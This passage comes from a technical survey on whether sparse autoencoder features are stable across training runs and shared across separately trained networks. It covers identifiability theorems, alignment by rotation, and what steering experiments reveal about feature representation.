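The 29% is hard to interpret, though. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, and runs that did might match less well. They also report using the same number of optimisation steps for every budget and using each activation only once. Both can't be true, because in batches of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. The small-budget runs may just have been trained for fewer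 steps.

More data alone cannot make features identifiable. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs on smaller and larger samples converge on the same features as both samples grow, but their proof assumes that the best solution is unique up to reordering and that training finds it.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tries to meet those two assumptions by changing the SAE. Nelson and colleagues first define what they want. Take two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution, with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$. The SAE is *nearly identifiable* if some signed permutation $\Pi$ (a reordering that may also flip signs) satisfies

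$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert D - D'\Pi^{\top}\rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

for almost every activation $x$. The same $\Pi$ has to align both the codes and the dictionaries. The definition has content only if the tolerances $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small, and it makes no claim about true features.

They then prove that a stable dictionary is not enough. For any $k$ of at least 2, there is a dictionary for which every continuous encoder with at most $k$ active atoms has a rival. The rival reconstructs the data equally well but uses different atoms on some inputs. The construction puts two pairs of atoms in one plane, for example

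$$d_1 = (1, 0),\quad d_2 = (0, 1),\quad d_3 = (0.89, 0.45),\quad d_4 = (0.45, 0.89)$$

The activation (1, 1) equals $d_1 + d_2$ and is also about $0.745\,d_3 + 0.745\,d_4$. Two encoders with the same dictionary and the same error can therefore use different features, one using the first pair on every input and the other using the second.

The proof places all the atoms in a subspace of only $k$ dimensions, whereas the atoms of any useful SAE for a language model would span more. It therefore shows that codes can be unstable even when the dictionary is stable, but not how often this happens in trained SAEs.

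### A condition that researchers can measure

Restricted isometry, which requires the decoder to nearly preserve the length of every sparse code, would rule out such dictionaries, but checking every combination of atoms is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues check only the combinations that arise from pairs of inputs. Let $S$ be the set of atoms active on at least one of two independent inputs. The dictionary has the *approximate restricted isometry property* at level $\delta$ if, for almost every such $S$, the restricted isometry inequality holds with constant $\delta$ for all codes that use only atoms in $S$.

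Near-duplicate atoms still keep $\delta$ large under this relaxation. Since the two inputs are independent, any two atoms that ever fire will fall into the same $S$ for some pair of inputs, so $\delta$ can't be smaller than their absolute cosine. The relaxation helps with larger sets, because most combinations of 80 atoms never arise.

Their main theorem says that two SAEs nearly agree on both dictionary and codes if each meets these conditions:

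- It has the approximate property at some level $\delta$ below 1.
- It reconstructs every activation to within a small error $\epsilon$.
- Every atom is, for some two inputs, the only atom they share, and no two atoms always occur together.
- For each set of active atoms that occurs, the coefficients vary in all $k$ directions and do not lie on a thin slice.

The proof follows the same plan as the uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries, with an allowance for error:

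1. Take a set of $k$ atoms that the first SAE uses together. Among the activations built from them, find $k$ sufficiently varied ones for which the second SAE also uses a single set of atoms. Both SAEs reconstruct these activations well, so the two sets of atoms span nearly the same subspace.
2. Pick two sets in the first SAE that share only atom $i$. The matching sets in the second SAE must also share exactly one atom, $j$.
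3. Atom $i$ lies close to both matching subspaces, and approximate isometry keeps those subspaces well apart except along atom $j$. So $d_i$ must be close to $d'_j$ or $-d'_j$.
4. With the atoms aligned, approximate isometry forces the codes to be close as well.

With everything else fixed, the disagreement shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ does. (After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues found while checking the proof in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, that their condition on varied coefficients was too weak. They replaced it with a stronger one.)

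How small must the error be? The theorem requires

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1-\left(\tfrac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are. For activations of length 1 and $k = 40$, the right side is at most about 0.007, even with $\delta = 0$ and the most favorable codes. The most accurate SAE that they trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to an error of nearly 40% of the activation's length. The theorem explains which properties help, but it guarantees nothing about SAEs this inaccurate.

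### Three changes to the TopK SAE

Nelson and colleagues make three changes, each added to the previous ones.

With signed features, the SAE keeps the $k$ coefficients that are largest in absolute value, so it does not need pairs of opposite atoms.

*A conditioning penalty.* For each input, the method takes the $2k$ atoms with the largest coefficients before sparsification and penalises their overlap. For atoms of length 1, the penalty equals

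$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j \,\in\, S}\cos^2(d_i, d_j)$$

On Pythia-160M, the penalty reduced the overlap among the atoms that the same input activates most strongly from 0.183 to 0.114. This is only slightly above the value for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, which would be about 79/768 = 0.10.

*A multi-step encoder.* This change is meant to close the amortisation gap left by one-step encoders. The new encoder repeats

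$$z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}\big(A\,z^{(t-1)} + W(x - b)\big)$$

five times, starting from zero, where AbsTopK is the signed selection rule just described. The learned matrix $A$ lets each coefficient respond to the others. If two atoms overlap and one is already active, for example, $A$ can lower the coefficient of the other.

They trained each 4,096-atom version with several seeds and measured how much the active atoms overlapped between runs. The synthetic data were noiseless sums of 4,096 true features in 768 dimensions. The features' directions were either independent or clustered.

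| Version | Synthetic, independent | Synthetic, clustered | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With signed features | 0.487 | 0.393 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With the penalty added | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With the multi-step encoder added | 0.997 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 of the 40 active atoms on an input. At 0.631 they share about 31.

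The synthetic results are good evidence that features can be recovered. When activations are sparse sums and the encoder is strong enough, nearly all of the instability disappears. With the earlier one-step encoder, the dictionaries were already quite similar, with an average cosine of 0.933, but the codes had an overlap of only 0.487. A slower greedy search using the same dictionaries raised the overlap to 0.913, which shows that the one-step encoder had limited agreement.

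Part of the gain from signed features on synthetic data came from how the data was generated. The true coefficients could be negative, so a TopK SAE with non-negative codes would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent the 4,096 features, but it had only 4,096.

### Why the most accurate version agrees least

On Pythia-160M, agreement and accuracy pull in different directions:

| Version | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched atoms | Difference between codes | Overlap under greedy search |
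|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.492 | 0.350 |
| With signed features | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.212 | 0.398 |
| With the penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.256 | 0.472 |
| With the multi-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.297 | 0.343 |

The multi-step version has the lowest error and the lowest overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck at different solutions, since the encoder can represent better solutions than the simple version finds. They also mention that 4,096 atoms may be too few for real activations.

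The theorem suggests why a better encoder could help stability on synthetic data but hurt it on Pythia. On synthetic data with independent features, it cut the error from 0.318 to 0.001, which leaves little room for two different solutions. On Pythia, the error fell only from 0.179 to 0.148, which leaves a great deal of room. The matrix $A$ also adds about 16.8 million parameters to an SAE that otherwise has about 6.3 million, so there may be many more ways to reach a given error. The encoder can't be the only part that varies, because the dictionaries also became less alike and greedy search on them agreed less. Comparing the runs' final losses would help explain the differences. Equal losses with different dictionaries would favor the view that many descriptions are equally good, while unequal losses would point to failed optimisation.

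Which version is least stable also depends on the measure. If we weight disagreement by coefficient size, the multi-step version has considerably less disagreement between runs than plain TopK on Pythia (0.297 versus 0.492) and about the same on DINOv2. Its runs differ mainly in atoms with small coefficients.

The simple encoder's codes may agree across runs partly because it can compute only a narrow range of them. It may make the same choice in every run even when a thorough search would find several codes of similar quality. With signed features on Pythia, the SAE's own codes overlap by 0.631, while greedy search on the same dictionaries gives 0.398. The penalty also restricts the dictionary, because it separates atoms even where the network's own features have similar directions.

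The changes have modest drawbacks. With the SAE inserted, the language model's prediction loss was 3.974 for TopK, about 4.00 for the two versions with one-step encoders, and 3.906 for the multi-step version, which took five hours to train instead of four. In a test of removing a misleading cue from a classifier by zeroing atoms, TopK scored 0.381 and the three changed versions scored between 0.293 and 0.348. Nelson and colleagues note that the test may favor TopK, because a coefficient of zero marks the absence of a concept more clearly when coefficients cannot be negative.

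### Building atoms from the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict the dictionary directly. In their method, every atom is a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be too expensive, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres $C$ and train only the weights $W$ and a small correction $\Lambda$:

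$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

An average of activations can come close to a single feature even if no activation contains that feature alone. Suppose there are ten orthogonal features and every activation is the sum of two of them. The average of the nine activations that contain the first feature has a cosine of 0.95 with it, because the other nine features each contribute a ninth as much. Averaging would not separate features that always occur together.

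On DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from different runs was 0.927 for the method and 0.542 for TopK. The method explained 89.3% of the variance, almost as much as TopK (89.5%). Older matrix factorisation methods were about as stable but explained at most 67%.

The fixed-dictionary objection has some force here. In the code printed in Fel and colleagues' paper, the cluster centres never change, $W$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ starts at zero. Each atom therefore starts as a particular cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres start with the same dictionary. In Brzozowski and Chung's experiment, a shared start of this kind raised the average cosine of ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2 from 0.57 to 0.93. This shared start could account for nearly all of the improvement attributed to the constraint. A fairer test would recompute the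 centres from new data with a new seed and start the weights at random.

Tests with known answers give better evidence that the method finds structure. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, then checked whether some atom detected each object. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was right 95% of the time and TopK 81%. A detector that never fires would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the set's size, so TopK learned little. Clustering alone scored 77%, so the cluster centres do not by themselves explain the archetypal SAE's score. The archetypal SAE's atoms also aligned more closely with the directions that image classifiers use for their classes.

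The two most similar atoms in the archetypal dictionary had a cosine of 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK, a drawback that the stability score doesn't reflect. By Nelson and colleagues' standard, $\delta$ would be at least 0.973, and a dictionary that reappears in every run could still leave the codes for such atoms undetermined.

### Putting the atoms in order

Another approach gives every atom a fixed rank. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) introduced the technique for ordinary autoencoders. During training, the input is reconstructed from only the first $\ell$ units, where $\ell$ is chosen at random, so the first unit has to be useful alone, the second alongside the first, and so on. Matryoshka SAEs use a few such cut-off points. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to every position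 in the dictionary.

Suppose two orthogonal features each have a coefficient of 1 when present, and one is present on 50% of inputs and the other on 10%. The one-atom reconstruction has an average squared error of 0.1 if the common feature comes first and 0.5 if the rare one does. Minimizing the loss therefore puts the common feature first in every run.

Differences in feature order don't lower measured stability, because matching ignores order. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the ordered loss recovers the true atoms in order of frequency, but they already assume a spark large enough to make the features unique up to reordering and scaling.

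The theorem also fails as stated, because the ordered loss can be lower for a blend of the true features than for the features themselves. Suppose about half of the activations equal the earlier direction $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and the rest equal $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with one active atom per input. The true dictionary has an error of 0.5 with one atom and 0 with both, for an average of 0.25. If the first atom instead points halfway between $d_1$ and $d_2$ and the SAE uses it for every input, the error is 0.2 with one atom or both, so the average is lower although the full reconstruction is worse. This contradicts the lemma behind the theorem, that any dictionary minimising the ordered loss also minimises the ordinary one.

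In one synthetic test, with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE nevertheless did much better than the others:

| SAE type | Average cosine with the true features | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.814 | 0.664 |
| TopK | 0.479 | 0.572 |
| Matryoshka, fixed cut-offs | 0.502 | 0.538 |
| Matryoshka, random cut-offs | 0.480 | 0.531 |

If two runs each have a cosine of 0.814 with the truth and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other should be about 0.814² = 0.66, which is the value measured for the ordered SAE. Its runs seem to agree because each is near the truth. The TopK runs agree with each other more than with the truth, so something other than the true features must contribute to their agreement. The test may favor the ordered SAE, whose reconstruction error was also less than a third of TopK's. In a second synthetic test, where features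 were about equally common, both SAEs reached about 0.9.

On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues compared SAEs with 4,096 atoms across nine seeds. The ordered SAE was less stable on average than both Matryoshka variants. Its early atoms were more stable than those of the variant with random cut-offs, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 atoms. The ordered SAE's reconstruction was also slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses.

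The late atoms seem to have learned little. An atom near the end of the order affects only the reconstructions that include nearly the whole dictionary, so training rarely adjusts it. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M with the same initial weights but different text, the average cosine over the whole dictionary rose to 0.8 and the order was almost identical. They attribute this to late atoms staying near their starting positions. Like the atoms of the fixed dictionary, these late atoms match closely across runs only if the runs share a starting point.

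### Combining several runs

Researchers can also leave the SAE unchanged and combine the results of several runs. The simplest method matches atoms across runs and averages each group. This works well if every run finds the same feature with its own error. If ten runs each have a cosine of 0.814 with a true feature and their errors are unrelated, their average would have a cosine of about 0.98. Averaging works badly if the runs learned different axes for the same plane. For example, averaging an atom at 0 degrees with one at 60 degrees gives a direction at 30 degrees, which is as arbitrary as the original two.

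A vote keeps only the features that reappear in enough training runs. Suppose we train 20 SAEs and keep every feature found in at least half of them. A feature that reappears in 75% of runs passes 99.6% of the time, and one that reappears in 25% passes 1.4% of the time. Two teams that each train 20 SAEs would therefore make nearly the same decisions about these features, even though single runs often disagree. The vote measures which features recur without making any SAE more stable, and it takes 20 times the compute of training one SAE. An artefact that recurs in most runs also passes as easily as a true feature.

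Someone could instead train several SAEs jointly, with a penalty for differences between their dictionaries. A strong enough penalty would make the dictionaries identical whatever the data, so agreement within the group would not be evidence of structure in the data. The meaningful comparison is between this group and a second one trained separately from new starting weights.

Neither kind of combination removes the cause of unstable atoms. When training resumed on Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary, some atoms drifted to less reproducible directions, so keeping the stable atoms fixed probably has at least a small downside.

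## Do separately trained networks contain the same features?

Most of the seed tests so far, including those of Paulo and Belrose, retrained the SAE and kept the network fixed. Retraining the network with another seed is a harder test, because a feature passes only if the task and the training data lead different networks to learn it. A feature that fails may still describe one network correctly, which is enough for someone who monitors only that network.

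### Why raw cosines fail

Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared vector, the *residual stream*, and adds its output to it. If every layer applies a rotation $Q$ to its output before adding it, and undoes $Q$ on what it reads, the network makes the same predictions (provided we first fold the scaling weights of its normalisation steps into neighbouring layers), but each feature direction $d$ becomes $Qd$.

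Rotating the earlier directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each direction has a cosine of 0 with its rotated version, but $d_2$ has a cosine of 0.8 with the rotated $d_1$. A test with the usual threshold of 0.7 would miss both true pairs and wrongly match $d_2$ with the rotated $d_1$.

Researchers can handle an unknown rotation between two networks' residual streams by estimating it and undoing it, or they can compare features by when they fire on the same texts, which requires no shared coordinates. Neurons inside an MLP have less freedom than the residual stream because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. With ReLU, we can reorder the neurons and rescale each by a positive number without changing the network's function, as long as we adjust the adjacent weights to match, but a general rotation would change the function.

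### What equal outputs imply

If two networks assign the same probabilities to every next token, how different can their activations be? Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answer this for models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)^\top g(y')}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of $M$ numbers that the network computes from the text $x$ just before its output, and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for the token $y$. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form. The theorem requires a *diversity condition*. In its simplest version, the $M$ differences $g(y_i) - g(y_0)$ must be linearly independent in both networks for some choice of tokens $y_0, \dots, y_M$. GPT-2 has enough tokens for this, since its vocabulary of about 50,000 is far larger than $M$. An image classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if $M$ is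 at most 9.

Let $f, g$ and $f', g'$ be two networks with equal probabilities. The proof is short:

1. The ratio $p(y_i \mid x)/p(y_0 \mid x)$ is the same in both networks. Taking its logarithm removes the denominator and gives

$$\big(g'(y_i) - g'(y_0)\big)^\top f'(x) = \big(g(y_i) - g(y_0)\big)^\top f(x)$$

2. Write this equation for $i = 1, \dots, M$, and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, $L'$ and $L$. Then $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$.
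3. By the diversity condition, $L'$ is invertible, so $f'(x) = A f(x)$ with $A = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top$. The matrix $A$ is invertible too, and it is the same for every text.

This determines the space but no axes within it, which makes it the weakest of the levels listed earlier. $A$ also need not be a rotation, so it can change the angles between directions. For example, if it scales the second coordinate by 0.1, the orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

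The theorem is more useful when combined with sparsity. If the first network's activations are sparse sums, $f(x) = Dz$, then the second's are $f'(x) = (AD)z$, with the same code and different atoms. Because $A$ is invertible, it keeps independent atoms independent, so $D$ and $AD$ have the same spark. Where the uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries applies exactly, networks with equal outputs must therefore have features that fire on the same inputs. The argument is weaker when there is reconstruction error, because $A$ can push well-separated atoms close together. The argument also covers only the last representation. Researchers train most of their SAEs on middle layers, which could be quite different in two networks that reach the same $f(x)$.

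*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and lets the two networks have different numbers of dimensions. Equal outputs then imply a linear relation only between the parts of the representations that affect the output. Suppose $f(x)$ has three coordinates, but all differences between token vectors lie in the plane of the first two. The third coordinate never changes a probability, so a network can store anything there, and an SAE may find features in it that another network with the same outputs lacks.

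Marconato and colleagues also ask which linear properties equivalent networks share. In one example, a linear classifier uses a network's representation of a text to predict how the network would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" were appended. Such a classifier exists either for all equivalent networks or for none, under conditions that amount to the property lying in the part of the representation that affects the output. The direction that encodes the property may still differ between networks.

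### Outputs that are close but not equal

Real networks never have exactly equal outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that even when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two networks' outputs is tiny, their representations may not be related by any linear map.

A small version of the construction uses four labels in two dimensions. The first network spaces its label vectors evenly around a circle in the order cat, dog, car, truck, and the second uses the order cat, car, dog, truck. Each label vector has length 10, and each image's representation has length 1 and points towards the vector for its correct label. Both networks give every image's correct label a probability above 0.9999, and the average KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. But no linear map takes the first network's representations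 to the second's, because linear maps take opposite vectors to opposite vectors, and cat and car are opposite in the first network but at right angles in the second.

The two networks differ only in how they rank the wrong labels, which barely affects the KL divergence because those labels have such small probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance, based on how log-probability ratios vary, so that unlikely labels also count. They prove that when two networks are close by this measure, that does limit how far their representations can be from a linear relation.

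They also found the problem in practice, in some networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) that performed about equally well but had quite different representations. On synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues likewise report that representations come closer to being linearly related as data, network size and training increase. Language models often spread probability over many next tokens, so this construction is more limited for them than for a classifier that nearly always gives one class almost all the probability. Still, almost every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 is very unlikely in any given context, so similar losses alone do not establish that two language models' representations are linearly related.

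### Comparing features by when they fire

Researchers compared networks this way long before SAEs. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues compared image networks trained from different starting weights. They found that some units had counterparts in the other networks and some did not. Some groups of units also spanned the same subspace in different networks, though the individual units lay along different axes within it. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024) later compared GPT-2 models trained with different seeds and found that only a small share of neurons recur. The models could still share many *features*, since two networks could combine the same features into neurons differently.

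Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, compare SAE features across language models. They pair features from two models when the features' activations correlate, meaning that they fire strongly on the same tokens. Then they measure whether the paired features are arranged similarly in the two feature spaces, for instance whether neighbouring features in one model have partners that are neighbours in the other. They report similar feature spaces across models, though the overall arrangement can be similar even if many individual features have no good partner.

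Sparse codes also seem to match better across models than raw activations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) takes samples of 1,000 inputs, finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each of two models, and counts how many neighbours the models share. The expected overlap by chance is about 0.1 neighbours. The overlap was typically higher for TopK SAE codes than for the activations they came from, especially between models of different modalities, such as images and text. This score also compares whole codes, so it can't identify which features are shared.

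### The claim of a random rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that networks trained with different seeds have the same features in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. The evidence comes from a toy transformer that matches brackets and from nine versions of Pythia-70M with different seeds. McCann, an independent researcher, makes the same claim in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, and asks for scrutiny of the random rotation in particular.

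The main test trains an SAE on one network and applies it, encoder and decoder together, to another network's activations. McCann then fits a rotation by the *Procrustes* method. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the two networks' centred activations on the same tokens. The method finds the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises $\lVert XR - Y \rVert$. If $X^\top Y$ has the singular value decomposition $U \Sigma V^\top$, the answer is $R = UV^\top$. On Pythia-70M, the averages for the layers tested fell in these ranges:

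| | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the other network's SAE | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's firing in the two networks | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a firing correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

A negative value in the first row means that the SAE did worse than always predicting the mean activation. The failure without rotation is convincing evidence that an SAE needs to be aligned before it is used on another network.

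McCann's own baseline undermines the recovery in the first row as evidence for shared features. On the toy network, random Gaussian vectors with the right mean and covariance scored between 0.94 and 0.98, and rotated activations scored between 0.976 and 0.990. An SAE can therefore score nearly as high on data that contain no features and match only in mean and covariance.

Firing correlations are more informative, because matching the covariance alone can't make a feature fire on the same tokens in two networks. Rotation clearly raises these correlations, but they stay moderate. A correlation of 0.44 means a feature's activity in one network accounts for about 19% of the variance of its activity in the other. Lim and colleagues found a median of 0.90 for two SAEs on the same network, though only among stable features. The correlations suggest that a substantial minority of features carry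 over well and many do not, whereas McCann concludes that rotation explains most of the difference between seeds, with a small residual.

The evidence that $R$ is *uniformly random* is weaker than it looks. Its distance from the identity matrix averages 31.99, compared with $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$ for a random rotation. But for any orthogonal matrix

$$\lVert R - I \rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

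so the distance depends only on the sum of the diagonal entries. It shows that the axes of one network have on average no relation to the same-numbered axes of the other. McCann also finds that the eigenvalues of $R$ are spread around the unit circle like those of a random rotation. A matrix that merely shifts every coordinate along by one place has evenly spread eigenvalues too. (McCann rules out permutations separately.) More importantly, two networks with no features in common would probably also yield a rotation that looks random, so its randomness is no evidence of shared features.

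The coordinates are much more stable within a single training run. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia model, the distance of $R$ from the identity was 16.81, so its average diagonal entry was about 0.72. The axes seem to have largely kept their directions, which is a simpler reading than the post's description of this as half of the orthogonal group.

One of McCann's results also conflicts with the rest. Before any rotation, at least 99% of SAE atoms at the middle layers of Pythia had a match in another network's SAE with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann attributes this to the decoders aligning while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But a decoder has to rebuild activations in the same coordinates its encoder reads. If those coordinates differed between networks by a random rotation, the best cosine among 4,096 atoms in 512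 dimensions should be about 0.18. The SAEs may have started from the same random dictionary and moved little in training, which would produce high cosines between any two networks. McCann doesn't report how the SAEs were initialised, but retraining them from different starting weights would test this possibility.

McCann also says that steering vectors moved between Pythia seeds have inverted effects. The evidence is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so it can show a larger change in the output but not a reversed one. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first but reports no test of this.

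### What a fitted alignment can create

A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable parameters, enough to make unrelated data look related. If we draw 100 random points for each of two networks and fit the best rotation between them, the two sets will have an overall cosine of about 0.95. With 65,536 random points, the number of activations McCann collected from each Pythia model, the cosine falls to about 0.08. Using more data therefore removes this problem, as does fitting the rotation on some texts and scoring it on others.

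Neither step removes a second problem, which is that part of the score may come from the shape of the data alone. Suppose one direction has most of the variance in each network. The best rotation will then align these two directions even if we shuffle the pairs, so that each activation in the first network is matched with the second network's activation on an unrelated token. An SAE could reconstruct such data fairly well, as it did the Gaussian noise. Fitting the rotation to shuffled pairs is the control that measures how large that part of the score is. McCann does not describe this control or a score on separate texts.

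Tests that require matching individual inputs are harder to pass by accident. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models trained separately on different languages. Given a sentence's representation in one model, the test is to find its translation among the representations in the other. Retrieval was correct 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time after one Procrustes rotation. Matching only the overall shape of the two sets of representations would not place each sentence next to its own translation.

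More flexible maps fit better but retrieved fewer translations than the rotation did. An unrestricted affine map, for example, lowered the average squared error from 0.689 to 0.439. The paper attributes the worse retrieval to distortion, since an affine map can stretch axes by different amounts while a rotation preserves angles. Reconstruction error alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an alignment is correct. The result is good evidence that the spaces have a similar geometry, but it concerns whole sentences, and many different sets of features could produce the same geometry.

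Even when features in two networks really do match, the match may come from the input and not from anything the networks learned, as Heap and colleagues' work on random networks suggests. Comparisons between trained networks therefore need a baseline of untrained networks with the same architecture.

### One dictionary for several networks

Researchers can also train one dictionary on several networks at once instead of matching separate SAEs. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* trains a single SAE that takes the activations of any one of several vision models and reconstructs those of the others. *SPARC* (2025) also requires the same atoms to be active for every network on a given input. Agreement that the training requires is not evidence that the networks contain the same features, and the same caution applies to agreement between SAEs trained jointly on one network.

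Joint training can also hide real differences. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) studies image and text embeddings in which the two directions for one concept are close but distinct. A shared SAE tended to merge them into one direction, with larger errors in reconstruction and feature recovery. Separate SAEs, whose features were matched by a permutation after training, kept the two directions distinct.

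A better test is to add a network that had no part in the original training. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary on three of four language-model families, freezes the parts those models use, and then trains only the encoder, decoder and biases of the fourth. The added model's reconstruction explained 75% to 79% of the variance, at least 97.9% of what it explained when that model was included in the joint training. However, a new encoder and decoder can learn a great deal by themselves. If the features are shared, each atom should fire on the same new texts in the added model as in the original three, and this agreement should be far more frequent than after adaptation on shuffled texts.

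### What would settle it

To settle the question, researchers could train five networks that differ only in their seeds, then train five SAEs on each network from different starting weights. Agreement between SAEs trained on the same network is the upper limit on the agreement to expect across networks. If 75% of features recur within a network and 60% recur across networks, roughly four-fifths of the reproducible features are shared. If only 15% recur across networks, most of the reproducible features are specific to one network.

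To count as recurring, a feature and its partner in another network should fire on the same tokens in texts that weren't used to match them, and should agree more closely than shuffled pairs or features from untrained networks do. They should also have the same effect on the output. To test this, researchers can remove each feature from its network and compare how the probability of each token changes. If the networks share a vocabulary, this comparison needs no alignment, because both networks assign probabilities to the same tokens.

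McCann's toy networks suggest that this last test may be hard to pass. The networks' outputs were almost identical, with an average KL divergence below 0.0002. But the effects of removing each of ten corresponding components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between networks. Those components were whole parts of the network, such as attention heads, and the same experiment has not yet been done on single features.

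## What does successful steering show about a feature?

When someone adds a feature's direction to a network's activations and the output changes as predicted, it is tempting to conclude that the network represents the concept in that direction. That conclusion runs together three claims:

- *Control*: adding the vector changes the behavior in question.
- *Specificity*: adding the vector changes only concept C.
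- *Representation*: the vector is how the network represents C.

A steering experiment directly tests only control. In the notation of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it shows that

$$p(y \mid do(h := h + \alpha v))$$

varies with the strength $\alpha$, where $do$ means that the researcher sets the activation $h$ instead of just observing it. The paper calls such a vector a "control handle". To add that the network represents honesty, for instance, is to assert that honesty is a variable inside the network with its own causal role.

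Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, treat steering as a way to adapt models, alongside fine-tuning and prompting, and write that steering methods target specific causal variables. But they also argue that steering can succeed even if concepts are not exactly linear, as long as adding a vector at some places in the network has predictable effects. If so, successful steering is weak evidence about how the network represents the concept.

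### What survives each ambiguity

Adding a given vector to a given network has the same effect whichever dictionary the vector came from, so a successful steering result remains valid however ambiguous the dictionary is. The ambiguity does affect how we may describe the vector, and whether an instruction such as "raise this feature by 3" carries over to another run.

If two runs learn the same atoms up to permutation and scaling, steering with matching atoms moves the activation along the same line, but not necessarily by the same amount. If one run's atom is twice as long as the other's, raising its coefficient by 3 pushes the activation twice as far, and if signs are unconstrained, it may push the opposite way. Unit-length atoms and non-negative codes remove both problems.

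Component-wise transforms preserve specificity, because changing one coordinate still changes only one factor, but they don't preserve equal steps. If one run's coordinate is the cube of another's, raising the cubed coordinate by 1 moves the original from 1 to 1.26, but from 3 to only 3.04. A larger dose then gives more of the factor, but twice the dose doesn't necessarily give twice as much. These transforms arise only with nonlinear decoders, where changing one coordinate may also move the activations along a curve, which no single steering vector can follow.

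When features can be mixed within a group, steering can be specific to the group but not to a single feature independently of how the group is divided. For example, raising the red value of a grey patch changes one feature in a red-green-blue scheme, but can change all three in a hue-saturation-brightness scheme. Only colour changes in either scheme, but the number of features that change depends on the scheme.

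Under an arbitrary linear mixture, one run's single feature can be another run's combination. If one run has the atoms $d_1$ and $d_2$ and another has $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 - d_2$, then

$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 - d_2)$$

so the same push turns up one feature in the first run and two in the second. Suppose that adding $d_1$ makes the output French and adding $d_2$ makes it formal. The second run's atom $d_1 + d_2$ then does both, and a researcher who measures only French would take it for a French feature. Measuring formality as well would reveal the mixture, so steering can sometimes separate descriptions that reconstruction error cannot. (This is also why Joshi and colleagues prove recovery up to permutation and scaling before they use their decoder's directions to steer single concepts.)

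### Different vectors, same output

Another ambiguity comes from the layers after the one we steer. Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the later layers don't depend on the third. Then steering with (1, 0, 0) and steering with (1, 0, 5) have the same effect, although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.20$. Replacing the 5 with any other number wouldn't change the effect.

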